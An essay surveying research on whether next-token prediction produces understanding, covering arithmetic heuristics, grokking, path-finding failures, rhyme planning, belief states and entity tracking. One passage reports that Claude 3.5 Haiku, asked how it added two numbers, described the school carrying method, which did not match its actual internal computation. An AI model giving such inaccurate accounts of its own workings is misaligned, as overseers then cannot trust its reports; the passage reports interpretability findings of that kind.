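The LAMBADA benchmark gives some evidence that people are better at predicting such words. The task is to predict one word that depends on a broad stretch of the preceding passage. *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports a perplexity of 8.6 (3.1 bits) for GPT-2. For GPT-3, it reports 3.0 (1.6 bits) without examples and 1.92 (0.9 bits) with a few. OpenAI put human perplexity between 1 and 2, or at most 1 bit, but gave no source. So GPT-2 was probably at least two bits worse than people on this task, though apparently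 better than them on web text in general, and GPT-3 closed most of the gap.

The benchmark includes only passages for which two people had independently found the right word, so the comparison favors people, just as a set of words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly would favor GPT-2. Also, even when predicting a word requires a long passage, the word may just be a name that appeared earlier in it.

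Anyone who makes this reply can no longer rely on a single number. They need some prior view of what understanding involves to choose the words that matter, and they need people to bet on those words to measure how predictable they are. Bets of Cover and King's kind would suit this well, since people can put a probability on a choice between "is" and "was" much more easily than on a choice among 50,000 tokens.

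### Equal losses and different abilities

Two models with the same total loss can have different abilities, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in missing words in text from an artificial grammar. Because they had written the grammar, they knew that the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They then tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal representation of a sentence to identify hidden grammatical symbols that had generated it.

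| Predictor | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same design and almost the same loss, but differed by about seven percentage points on both tasks. The lookup table had the lowest possible loss and did worst. It is a small version of the giant table that could in principle reach that loss without representing anything about ice cream. The result also affects the guarantee by Saunshi and colleagues, which includes a term τ for the task loss that would remain if a model's probabilities were exactly right. Here τ was large, and an ordinary network did better than the table even though the table's probabilities were exactly right.

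Liu and colleagues found similar differences between large and small models with nearly equal losses, and between earlier and later copies of one model after its loss had stopped falling. They argue that each random batch of text keeps shifting the parameters even after that point, and that the parameters drift towards regions where small changes raise the loss least. Models in these flatter regions did better on the tests. So the training method can make one solution more likely than another with the same loss.

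The experiment used artificial text and models whose loss was close to the lowest possible. No large model of real language has come that close. Models with equal loss near the minimum make nearly identical predictions, so the models in the experiment differed in how easily a classifier could use their internal representations. Far from the minimum, models with equal loss can also make different predictions. For example, one may be better at predicting names and another at arithmetic.

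Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether average loss leaves out useful information of this second kind. They trained a small network to forecast language models' scores on 66 tasks from the early part of a training run. A standard formula that converts average loss into a score had a mean error of 3.56 percentage points, even though they gave it the true later loss. The network's mean error was 1.99 points. About 90% of the improvement came from the flexible network and the language model's earlier scores, and about 10% came from the losses on 256,000 individual tokens. Adding the average loss instead of the token losses didn't improve the forecasts.

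The individual losses therefore contain some information about a model's abilities that the average leaves out, but in this test it made a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point. Hu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same average loss could have different abilities because their losses are spread differently over tokens, but they didn't check this directly by comparing pairs of models with the same average loss.

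### Why newer systems don't settle it

AI systems in 2026 can prove difficult theorems and write large programs, but these abilities can't replace the comparisons as evidence about next-word prediction, because developers also trained the systems with reinforcement learning. In a typical version, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of whatever led to the correct ones. The reward depends on solving the problem, whether or not the solution resembles anything a person would have written.

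Suppose a model trained further with rewards solves a problem that its base model almost never could. The base model may have had the necessary skill but used it only once in a hundred attempts, in which case the later training mostly made it reliable. Or the base model may have had only parts of the skill, and the later training combined them. The model's success is compatible with both explanations, and its loss on ordinary text doesn't help us choose between them, because later training can make that loss worse while making the model better at the problem.

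Failures are just as ambiguous. If a chatbot loses track of a story, its base model may never have learned to follow one, or later training may have damaged that ability.

Researchers could separate the contributions of prediction and reinforcement learning by giving the same reinforcement learning to several base models that share a design and differ only in how much prediction training they had. If the models with more prediction training gained much more from reinforcement learning, prediction had supplied something that rewards alone could not. Researchers would also need to control the training text, since recent base models may learn from worked solutions written by other systems that had already been through reinforcement learning. A base model trained on those solutions would have benefited indirectly from rewards.

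Older and weaker models avoid much of this problem. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 only to predict text, most of it written before language models could produce much text worth learning from. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot explain how it did simple arithmetic or unscrambled anagrams after seeing a few examples.

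## General rules or shortcuts

GPT-3 may have done its sums by applying a rule for addition, or by relying on remembered sums and rules of thumb. The difference matters for the fourth premise, which requires training to find general solutions and not only shortcuts. Arithmetic is a convenient test because we know the general solution and researchers can look for it inside a model.

### A table of sums or a rule for adding

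*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect a network to learn the general rule. Gwern calls neural networks "lazy", meaning that they start with whatever is quickest to learn, usually memorized pieces of the data or superficial features. He guesses that a network could memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorizing takes less space until there are more sums than that to learn.

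But a table of sums grows quickly. A table could cover the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, while numbers below a million form a trillion pairs, nearly six times GPT-3's parameter count. A rule for adding digits and carrying barely grows. Since no table could hold every sum in a web-sized corpus, Gwern argues, the simplest solution that predicts them accurately eventually "just is arithmetic". He adds that the change from memorizing to arithmetic may be abrupt.

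The argument requires a model with enough capacity to represent the rule but too little to store a table that predicts nearly as well. A larger model can store a larger table.

Whether a model learns a rule or a shortcut also depends on the data. Ordinary text contains many small sums, prices and dates but few sums of six-digit numbers, so a table of common sums could remove most of the loss on arithmetic. As in the grandfather example, the remaining loss might be too small for the model to learn the rule from it. But training rarely repeats a passage many times, so a memorized sum helps only if the same sum appears elsewhere, while a rule for addition helps with every new sum.

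Finally, training has to prefer simple solutions. Gwern writes that a sprawling table would be penalized, but the loss has no term for the size or complexity of a solution, so any penalty must come from the model's limited capacity or from the way training works. He suggests that a large network contains countless small solutions at once and that the ones that overfit average out, which leaves a preference for simple ones. He acknowledges that researchers debate this heavily.

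Even if all of this holds, a model could combine many partial rules, each of which only narrows down the answer, instead of relying on a table or a single rule.

### From memorizing to computing

The clearest example of a network replacing a table with a rule is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small one-layer network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,800. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

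The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network calculates. It represents each number as an angle on a circle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. To add two numbers, the network combines their sines and cosines, using

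cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

One circle isn't enough, because with k = 1 an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% improved it slightly.

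Once the researchers knew the method, they looked for it in earlier copies of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the five frequencies harmed its answers on the training pairs more and more, so it must have been relying increasingly on the general method. Yet the intact network's loss barely changed on both training and unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as the network got rid of its memorized answers.

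The general method grew while the training loss stayed flat, which is awkward for an argument about the last bits of loss. The growth was driven by weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking every parameter towards zero. The network did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes the change as a competition between two circuits under this pressure. A table needs larger parameters overall with every pair it stores, while the rule needs the same size however many pairs it covers, so weight decay favors the rule once there are enough pairs. The theory predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

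But when Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough data, the delay disappeared, and its loss fell sharply on training pairs and unseen pairs at the same time. Language models are closer to this case, since most of the text they train on is new to them. A rule then lowers the loss more than a table does, as Gwern's argument requires.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the switch as a move from rote memorization to "principled understanding". Whatever we call it, gradient descent found an exact general method that nobody had programmed. But this network had only one thing to learn and couldn't reach a perfect score without learning it. A language model has to predict a whole corpus, and sums are a tiny part of that.

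### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method that language models use to do arithmetic. They studied four base models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, a Pythia model and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic.

The researchers gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer shifted, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, a few components copied the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the later layers computed the answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed to reach nearly the model's full performance.

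The researchers could assign 91% of these important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of all the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Many neurons each raised the probability of the right answer a little, and no single one determined it. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics".

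To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several patterns support every answer.

They also traced the heuristics through the training of Pythia, starting from the first saved copy that was good at arithmetic. The heuristics built up gradually, and at every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So the model had not relied on a memorized table before it used heuristics, and no exact algorithm had replaced them by the end of training.

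In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by following two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses a small memorized table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not what they had found inside it.

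The entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year, 1995, because the year before the first volume was 1959. When the researchers swapped it for the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. It was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to work out when a measurement would end. These are the kind of rare, small improvements in predicting ordinary text that Gwern's argument depends on, and the model made them with the same machinery it uses for addition problems. The researchers traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model, so their description is incomplete, but they tested the swap on the model itself.

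A method like the one in the small network may exist in language models too. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with numbers arranged on circles. Its example is finding the month six months after August. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which wraps around to month 2, February, on a circle of twelve months. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features, but see them as only part of a larger mixture.

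### Whether many heuristics make a rule

Partial rules can combine to give an exact answer, so a bag of heuristics may be less of a problem for the fourth premise than it appears when the only choices are a table and an algorithm. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68. One neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, others do the same for answers ending in 8, and others for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 meets all three conditions. The neurons can produce this answer even if 226 − 68 never appeared in training.

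The heuristics are also much more compact than a table. There are about 500,000 possible additions with no number above 1,000, but Nikankin and colleagues identified 3,200 important neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B. The network that learned modular addition also adds up clues, since each of its five circles leaves some doubt about the answer. But its clues fit together exactly for every pair of numbers, while the language model's only usually do.

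Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had plenty of relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but that their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right. A heuristic for answers between 150 and 180 also doesn't help with eight-digit numbers, whereas a person who can carry digits can add numbers of any length. These models represent a number like 226 as a single token, so they can't easily work digit by digit. Models that split numbers into digits might learn a different method.

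The model has memorized that six plus nine ends in five, but this isn't a shortcut in the fourth premise's sense, because it never gives a different answer from addition. The collection as a whole is less reliable, especially for numbers outside the range common in text.

So the evidence counts against Gwern's claim that the result "just is arithmetic", at least for these models. It supports the weaker claim that training finds partial rules, which extend to new cases resembling the common ones. A model could treat freezers the same way, with separate rules for cold places, melting, and food that someone has put away. It would get most stories about ice cream right without a single general account of heat.

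### Right answers that are unlikely text

When the clues leave room for doubt, a model that combines partial clues should err towards whatever is common in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted this from the training objective and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Each message has only one right answer, and how probable that answer is shouldn't matter. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

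Task frequency also mattered. A shift of 13 letters is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-letter shift, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" from the 12-letter shift. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

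A predictor that can't decode reliably is right to favor probable text. Suppose its partial decoding favors the correct sentence over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 100 times as common in text. Taking both into account, the rival is five times as likely to be correct. A predictor that decoded perfectly would have no doubt left, so the sentence's frequency wouldn't matter. The errors are therefore evidence of how far GPT-4 was from an ideal predictor, and they don't weaken the second premise. They are a real problem for the fourth premise, because GPT-4 could apply a rule in its familiar form but failed when one number in it changed.

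GPT-4 was also trained further after next-word prediction, which could have affected the results. McCoy and colleagues expected next-word prediction to matter more because that phase is much longer, and the errors went in the direction they had predicted.

Newer systems do much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing. It was almost as good at rare versions of the tasks as at common ones. For instance, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, and on the ciphers it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also returned on harder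 problems, such as when o1 had to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

More recent tests suggest that the basic skills have kept improving. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of trials without written reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. The two Claude models made no mistakes either way. But the test used only five items and didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones. *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026) found that even chat models that answer without long reasoning could decode a message, although it was an ordinary sentence in the common cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places.

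*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for generating better instructions. On ciphers, these helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do on reaching the end of the alphabet. If so, the models already had most of the parts of the rule but did not reliably combine them without help.

These successes don't isolate the effect of prediction, but they show that an older model's sensitivity to how probable a text is need not permanently limit systems built from language models.

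### A path that next-token training fails to find

In the cases so far, training found at least part of a rule. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task in which training fails to find a simple rule at all, even with plenty of examples.

The model has to find a path through a small network of numbered points, with several arms leading out from a central start. Suppose the start is 7, one arm runs 7 → 12 → 30 → 45, and another runs 7 → 88 → 3 → 61. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 61. The right answer is 7, 88, 3, 61. Every example has different numbers, so the model can't answer new examples from memory.

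Working backwards from the goal is easier than checking every arm. Only 3 leads to 61, only 88 leads to 3, and only 7 leads to 88. Reversing this sequence gives the answer.

As with ordinary text, the training program asks the model to predict each token of the answer given the correct tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing, and here it causes trouble in three steps:

1. To predict 3, the model receives "7, 88" and only has to find the connection that begins with 88. It can predict 61 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.
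2. The trick is easy, so the model learns it quickly. The loss on these tokens falls to almost zero, and they stop teaching the model anything.
3. That leaves 88, the first step away from the start. To choose it over 12, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, but it no longer gets any feedback on the separate steps. If it has to combine l operations, each from a set of C candidates, there are Cˡ combinations. Getting all but one of the operations right is no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no gradual route to the answer, just as with noisy parity.

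Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the examples perfectly. On new examples, the models chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five arms. This happened with small models trained from scratch, with a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and with Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, which confirmed that they had learned the trick.

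A model that guesses among five arms and gets every other token right has a loss of 2.3 bits on the first step and almost none on the rest. Its average loss per token falls as the arms get longer, although it has learned nothing about reaching the goal. All of this loss is avoidable, since the prompt determines the first step. The predictor with the lowest loss would therefore choose the correct arm, but training doesn't produce that predictor. This is evidence against the fourth premise but not against the second.

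The failure on the path task is different from a model drifting into nonsense as its errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it might recover by checking its work and backtracking. In the path task, the model never learned to predict the first step, so it has no good plan to return to.

Ordinary text can pose similar problems. The first line of a proof may introduce an odd-looking quantity that makes sense only given the theorem and the later steps. After that line, the rest may be easy to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories work this way too, because a writer may have to settle on the backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but they admit that this is hard to test. Sutskever's detective novel is an easier case in this respect, since the clues come before the culprit's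 name.

### Remedies and replies

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to give the path from the goal back to the start, even small models learned the task, because each step follows directly from the one before it. So the models could represent and learn the solution.

They also tried hiding the earlier parts of the answer during training, so the models could no longer use the trick. Most models then failed to fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples. The later tokens of the answer improved first, as we'd expect if the models were working backwards from the goal.

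Other researchers have changed the training objective. Some models learn to predict several future tokens at once, but Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting distant tokens exactly is too hard. They added a second objective, ranking tokens by how soon they will appear. Models trained this way solved path tasks on which both ordinary training and multi-token prediction failed. At 7 billion parameters, they also beat ordinarily trained models on seven of nine standard language benchmarks. The largest gain was on trivia questions, which don't obviously require planning.

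Training a model to predict further ahead can also create shortcuts. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also became more likely to go from A to D, a step that never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong, Liao and colleagues reduced such errors by training the model's internal predictions to match the states it would actually pass through.

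*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) questions whether teacher forcing alone makes the task hard. It reports that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in some other settings, and attributes part of the difficulty to how the task is represented. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point to theoretical work showing that next-token predictors can learn multi-step tasks if the training text spells out the steps first. Textbooks and worked solutions often do this, so the path-star task is a poor guide to how well models learn from them.

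### Planning a rhyme

A model trained on next-token prediction can sometimes learn to look ahead. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests it didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

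These features also affected the words in between. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with that word, often restructuring the sentence to fit it. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

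The path task and the couplet both require the model to prepare for a later word, but only the couplet lets it learn to do so gradually. A rough guess at the rhyme makes the words leading up to it a little easier to predict, and a better guess helps more. In the path task, a rough idea of the route doesn't help. This may explain why models learn to plan in the couplet but not in the path task. Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning may also come from later training.

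*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other models that parallel those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In all three families, a simple classifier could detect information about the coming rhyme in the model's internal activity at the end of the first line, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when they replaced this activity with activity from another couplet, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 turned out to depend on it. The other models may have carried information about the rhyme without using it to plan the line.

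## Keeping track of people and things in a text

If the butler in a novel dies in chapter three and someone answers from the pantry in chapter nine, a good prediction of the speaker should give the butler almost no probability, even if his name has often appeared near the word "pantry". If he had survived, he would be the obvious speaker. Confusing the two cases adds at most about one bit to the loss each time the difference matters. A model could avoid that loss by keeping a running record of who is alive, or by searching the earlier chapters for a death only when someone speaks.

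### Histories with different futures

Readers often can't be sure of the situation a text describes. Chapter three might end with the butler unconscious and a doctor on her way. The reader then has a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden situations that fit the text so far. Suppose death and recovery are equally likely at this point, and the doctor then leaves without a word. If novelists write this four times as often when the patient has died as when he has recovered, the probability that the butler is dead rises to 0.8 by Bayes' rule.

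In general, let η be the list of probabilities for the hidden situations, and let the table T⁽ˣ⁾ give the probability of moving from each situation to each other one while producing the token x. After x appears, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x and the new probabilities sum to 1.

An optimal predictor must distinguish two histories that imply different probabilities for later text, even if they imply the same next word. The probability of any stretch of future text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. If a predictor gave the same next-token probabilities after both histories, and after any text that followed them, it would give every possible continuation the same probability in both cases. If the true probabilities differ, some of its predictions must be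 wrong, and it has excess loss there. Merging two histories adds no loss if they imply the same probabilities for all future text.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe a source that endlessly prints a 0, a 1 and a random digit, in that order. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees either "01" or "10" should expect a 0 or a 1 next with equal probability. But if the next digit is a 0 in both cases, the reader who has seen "010" knows that a 0 follows, while the reader who has seen "100" knows that a 1 does. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same would predict the next digit equally well but would have to guess the one after it.

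Some networks read one token at a time and carry forward only a fixed-size memory. To predict optimally, they must keep in that memory everything about the earlier text that helps predict what follows. GPT-3 and most of its successors are transformers, which can look back at their internal results for every earlier token. A transformer could therefore retrieve a distinction from the earlier text when a word depends on it, instead of carrying it forward. Shai and colleagues accept that the mathematics has less obvious consequences for transformers, so they ran experiments.

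### Belief states inside small transformers

Researchers trained transformers on sources simple enough that they could calculate every belief state exactly. One source had three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state for this source consists of three probabilities, one per hidden state, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The transformer was trained only to predict the next token. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of its internal activity after the last layer to the three probabilities, the mapped points formed the fractal.

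A flexible enough map could produce a pattern that isn't in the network, so the experiment included several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief state went with which input collapsed all the points to the center of the triangle. The pattern also became sharper during training as the loss fell.

Another source printed two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next digit. The network represented these states differently, even though it didn't need to distinguish them to predict that digit. Distances between the network's representations of the belief states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the differences in next-digit probabilities much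 less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, which was spread across several. A network doesn't need to store belief states in this linear form to predict optimally, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the task perfectly without it.

These sources had only three to five hidden states. A novel has far more possible situations than there are values in a model's internal activity, so a language model could hold at best a compressed belief state. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network used what they found.

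### Beakers of colored liquid

Nobody can calculate the right belief state for a novel, so studies of language use short texts about situations that the researchers control. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used texts that list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They studied BART and T5, two models trained to restore missing passages in ordinary text and then trained further on the beaker texts. Unlike GPT-3, these models process a passage in both directions, so their activity at an early word can reflect later events. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read a beaker's final contents from the model's activity at the words that first described that beaker.

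The probe was right for about 75% of beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed was right for 63%, and a probe on a network with random parameters was right for 65%, so only the remaining 10 points or so are evidence of tracking. That gain disappeared when the researchers skipped the training on ordinary text. In a second set of texts, from an adventure game with keys and chests, the probe was right for 95% to 97% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state.

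Decoding a state like this shows that the information is present in the model's activity. But the model may not use that information, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) points out. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Li and colleagues wrote two texts in which the beakers started with the same contents. One text described draining the first beaker, and the other described draining the second. They took the model's internal activity for the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. The combined activity represented two empty beakers, which neither text described. The model then wrote the next instruction. With T5, 75% of these instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38% and 29% when the researchers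 used the unaltered activity for each text. With BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

So the models used the stored contents, at least in part, but the experiment doesn't show why they make mistakes. A model that writes about pouring from an empty beaker may have stored the wrong contents, or stored the right ones and failed to use them.

### Seven boxes

According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), Kim and Schuster (2023) showed that most of the beaker probe's accuracy came from trivial cases. They designed a harder test with seven boxes, in which a model reads a description of what each box contains and how the contents change. For example, Box 1 starts with a peach, then a watch is added, the peach is removed, and an apple is moved in from Box 0. The model has to complete "Box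 1 contains the" with the watch and the apple. A text can describe up to twelve such operations. Researchers score the boxes that changed separately from those that didn't, because a model can get the unchanged ones right by copying the first description.

Models trained only on text failed this test completely, even with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which had also trained heavily on code, was the first to succeed. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal compared open models in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) and found that a 13-billion-parameter model could do the task after training on 500 billion extra tokens of code, and a 7-billion-parameter model could do it after training on 2 trillion.

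A plausible reason is that programs constantly change the values of variables, and the next line often depends on the current value. Losing track of these values would then raise the loss more often in code than in prose. If so, models learned to track the contents of boxes through next-token prediction, but only from text where such tracking improved predictions often enough.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how these models track objects. They first trained probes on a 13-billion-parameter code model's activity at the last word before the answer. If the model kept a running inventory, a probe should be able to find every object's location in that activity. The probe found the right location for fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned, where chance was about 12%. A probe that only had to detect whether an object was in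 the box being asked about was right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%.

So the model gathers the relevant facts about a box all at once, when the text reaches a question about it, rather than updating an inventory along the way. Parts of the network pass along the position in the text where an object appears, and later parts copy the word at that position. When an object is removed from a box, the model gives the object a tag, which suppresses its name. The tag applies to the object globally, not only to the box it left, so we would expect errors if, for example, an object leaves one box and later turns up in another. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and confirmed them in tests.

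Such a model distinguishes between different histories, as low loss requires, but it does not maintain a representation of the room. In the novel, it would have to find the butler's death in the text again each time he might speak.

### Shuffling cups

Looking up an object's last mention works in the box task because the text names the apple whenever the apple moves. It doesn't work for a shell game, where an instruction like "swap the first and second cups" can move the coin without mentioning it.

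Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied transformers trained on tasks in which each step rearranges a set of items. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Li and colleagues found these transformers using a parallel method called an associative scan, which combines neighboring steps before working out what is under any cup. For instance, swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third always moves the first cup to third place and the other two forward by one. Eight swaps can be combined into four moves, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight. A thousand swaps need only ten rounds. This matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another.

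Tang and colleagues suspect that language models don't work this way on boxes because the text names the objects explicitly. So transformers can learn to follow a hidden sequence of changes, but ordinary text may rarely require them to.

### Short stories and plot holes

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the box task was more like executing a program than reading, so they wrote short stories about people tidying their rooms. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, finds a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet in the basket and puts the wallet in the box. The model passes if it gives a higher probability to a sentence in which Mia takes the coin from the basket than to one in which she takes it from somewhere else.

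Forty-eight people read similar stories, with 40 seconds for each story and 15 seconds to answer. When they chose between two answers, they were right 79% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89% on the simplest stories to 76% on the most complex ones they saw. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, was right 90% of the time, and two newer models with about 70 billion made almost no mistakes. The Pythia models are base models, so later training can't explain their scores. In another family, OLMo 2, training on instructions did not improve this kind of score and sometimes lowered it.

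To test whether the models relied on which objects usually go in which containers, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with things like volcanoes and happiness. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points.

This control doesn't rule out another shortcut. In every example story in the paper, a model could find the object by going to its last mention and taking the next container after "to" or "into". The rule works just as well for a made-up object, such as a "pothlard", as for a postcard. It would fail if Mia put the coin in the basket and then carried the basket upstairs. It also wouldn't help a model list everything in a container, as the box task requires. This may be why small models do well on the stories and badly on the boxes. The training text of both model families also included code, so the study can't show that prose alone is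 enough.

Longer stories are harder to test. Drożdż and Heilbron cite a 2025 study in which much larger models were worse than people at detecting plot holes, such as a dead character who speaks. Newer models may have improved. But keeping track of a coin for three sentences is much easier than noticing a contradiction between distant chapters. Gwern's example of a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later falls between the two in difficulty.

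### A board learned from moves

The clearest evidence that prediction can produce a record of a hidden state comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's pieces in a line between the new piece and one of the player's older pieces, and the trapped pieces change color. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves, in which each token was the name of a square. The lists don't include colors, flipped pieces or rules, but the legal moves depend on all of them.

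A probe could read the state of the board from the transformer's activity. When the researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit, even when no legal game could have led to the edited position. The transformer can't have memorized what to do in such positions. Later work found that probes work better when researchers label the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the right information in the wrong form.

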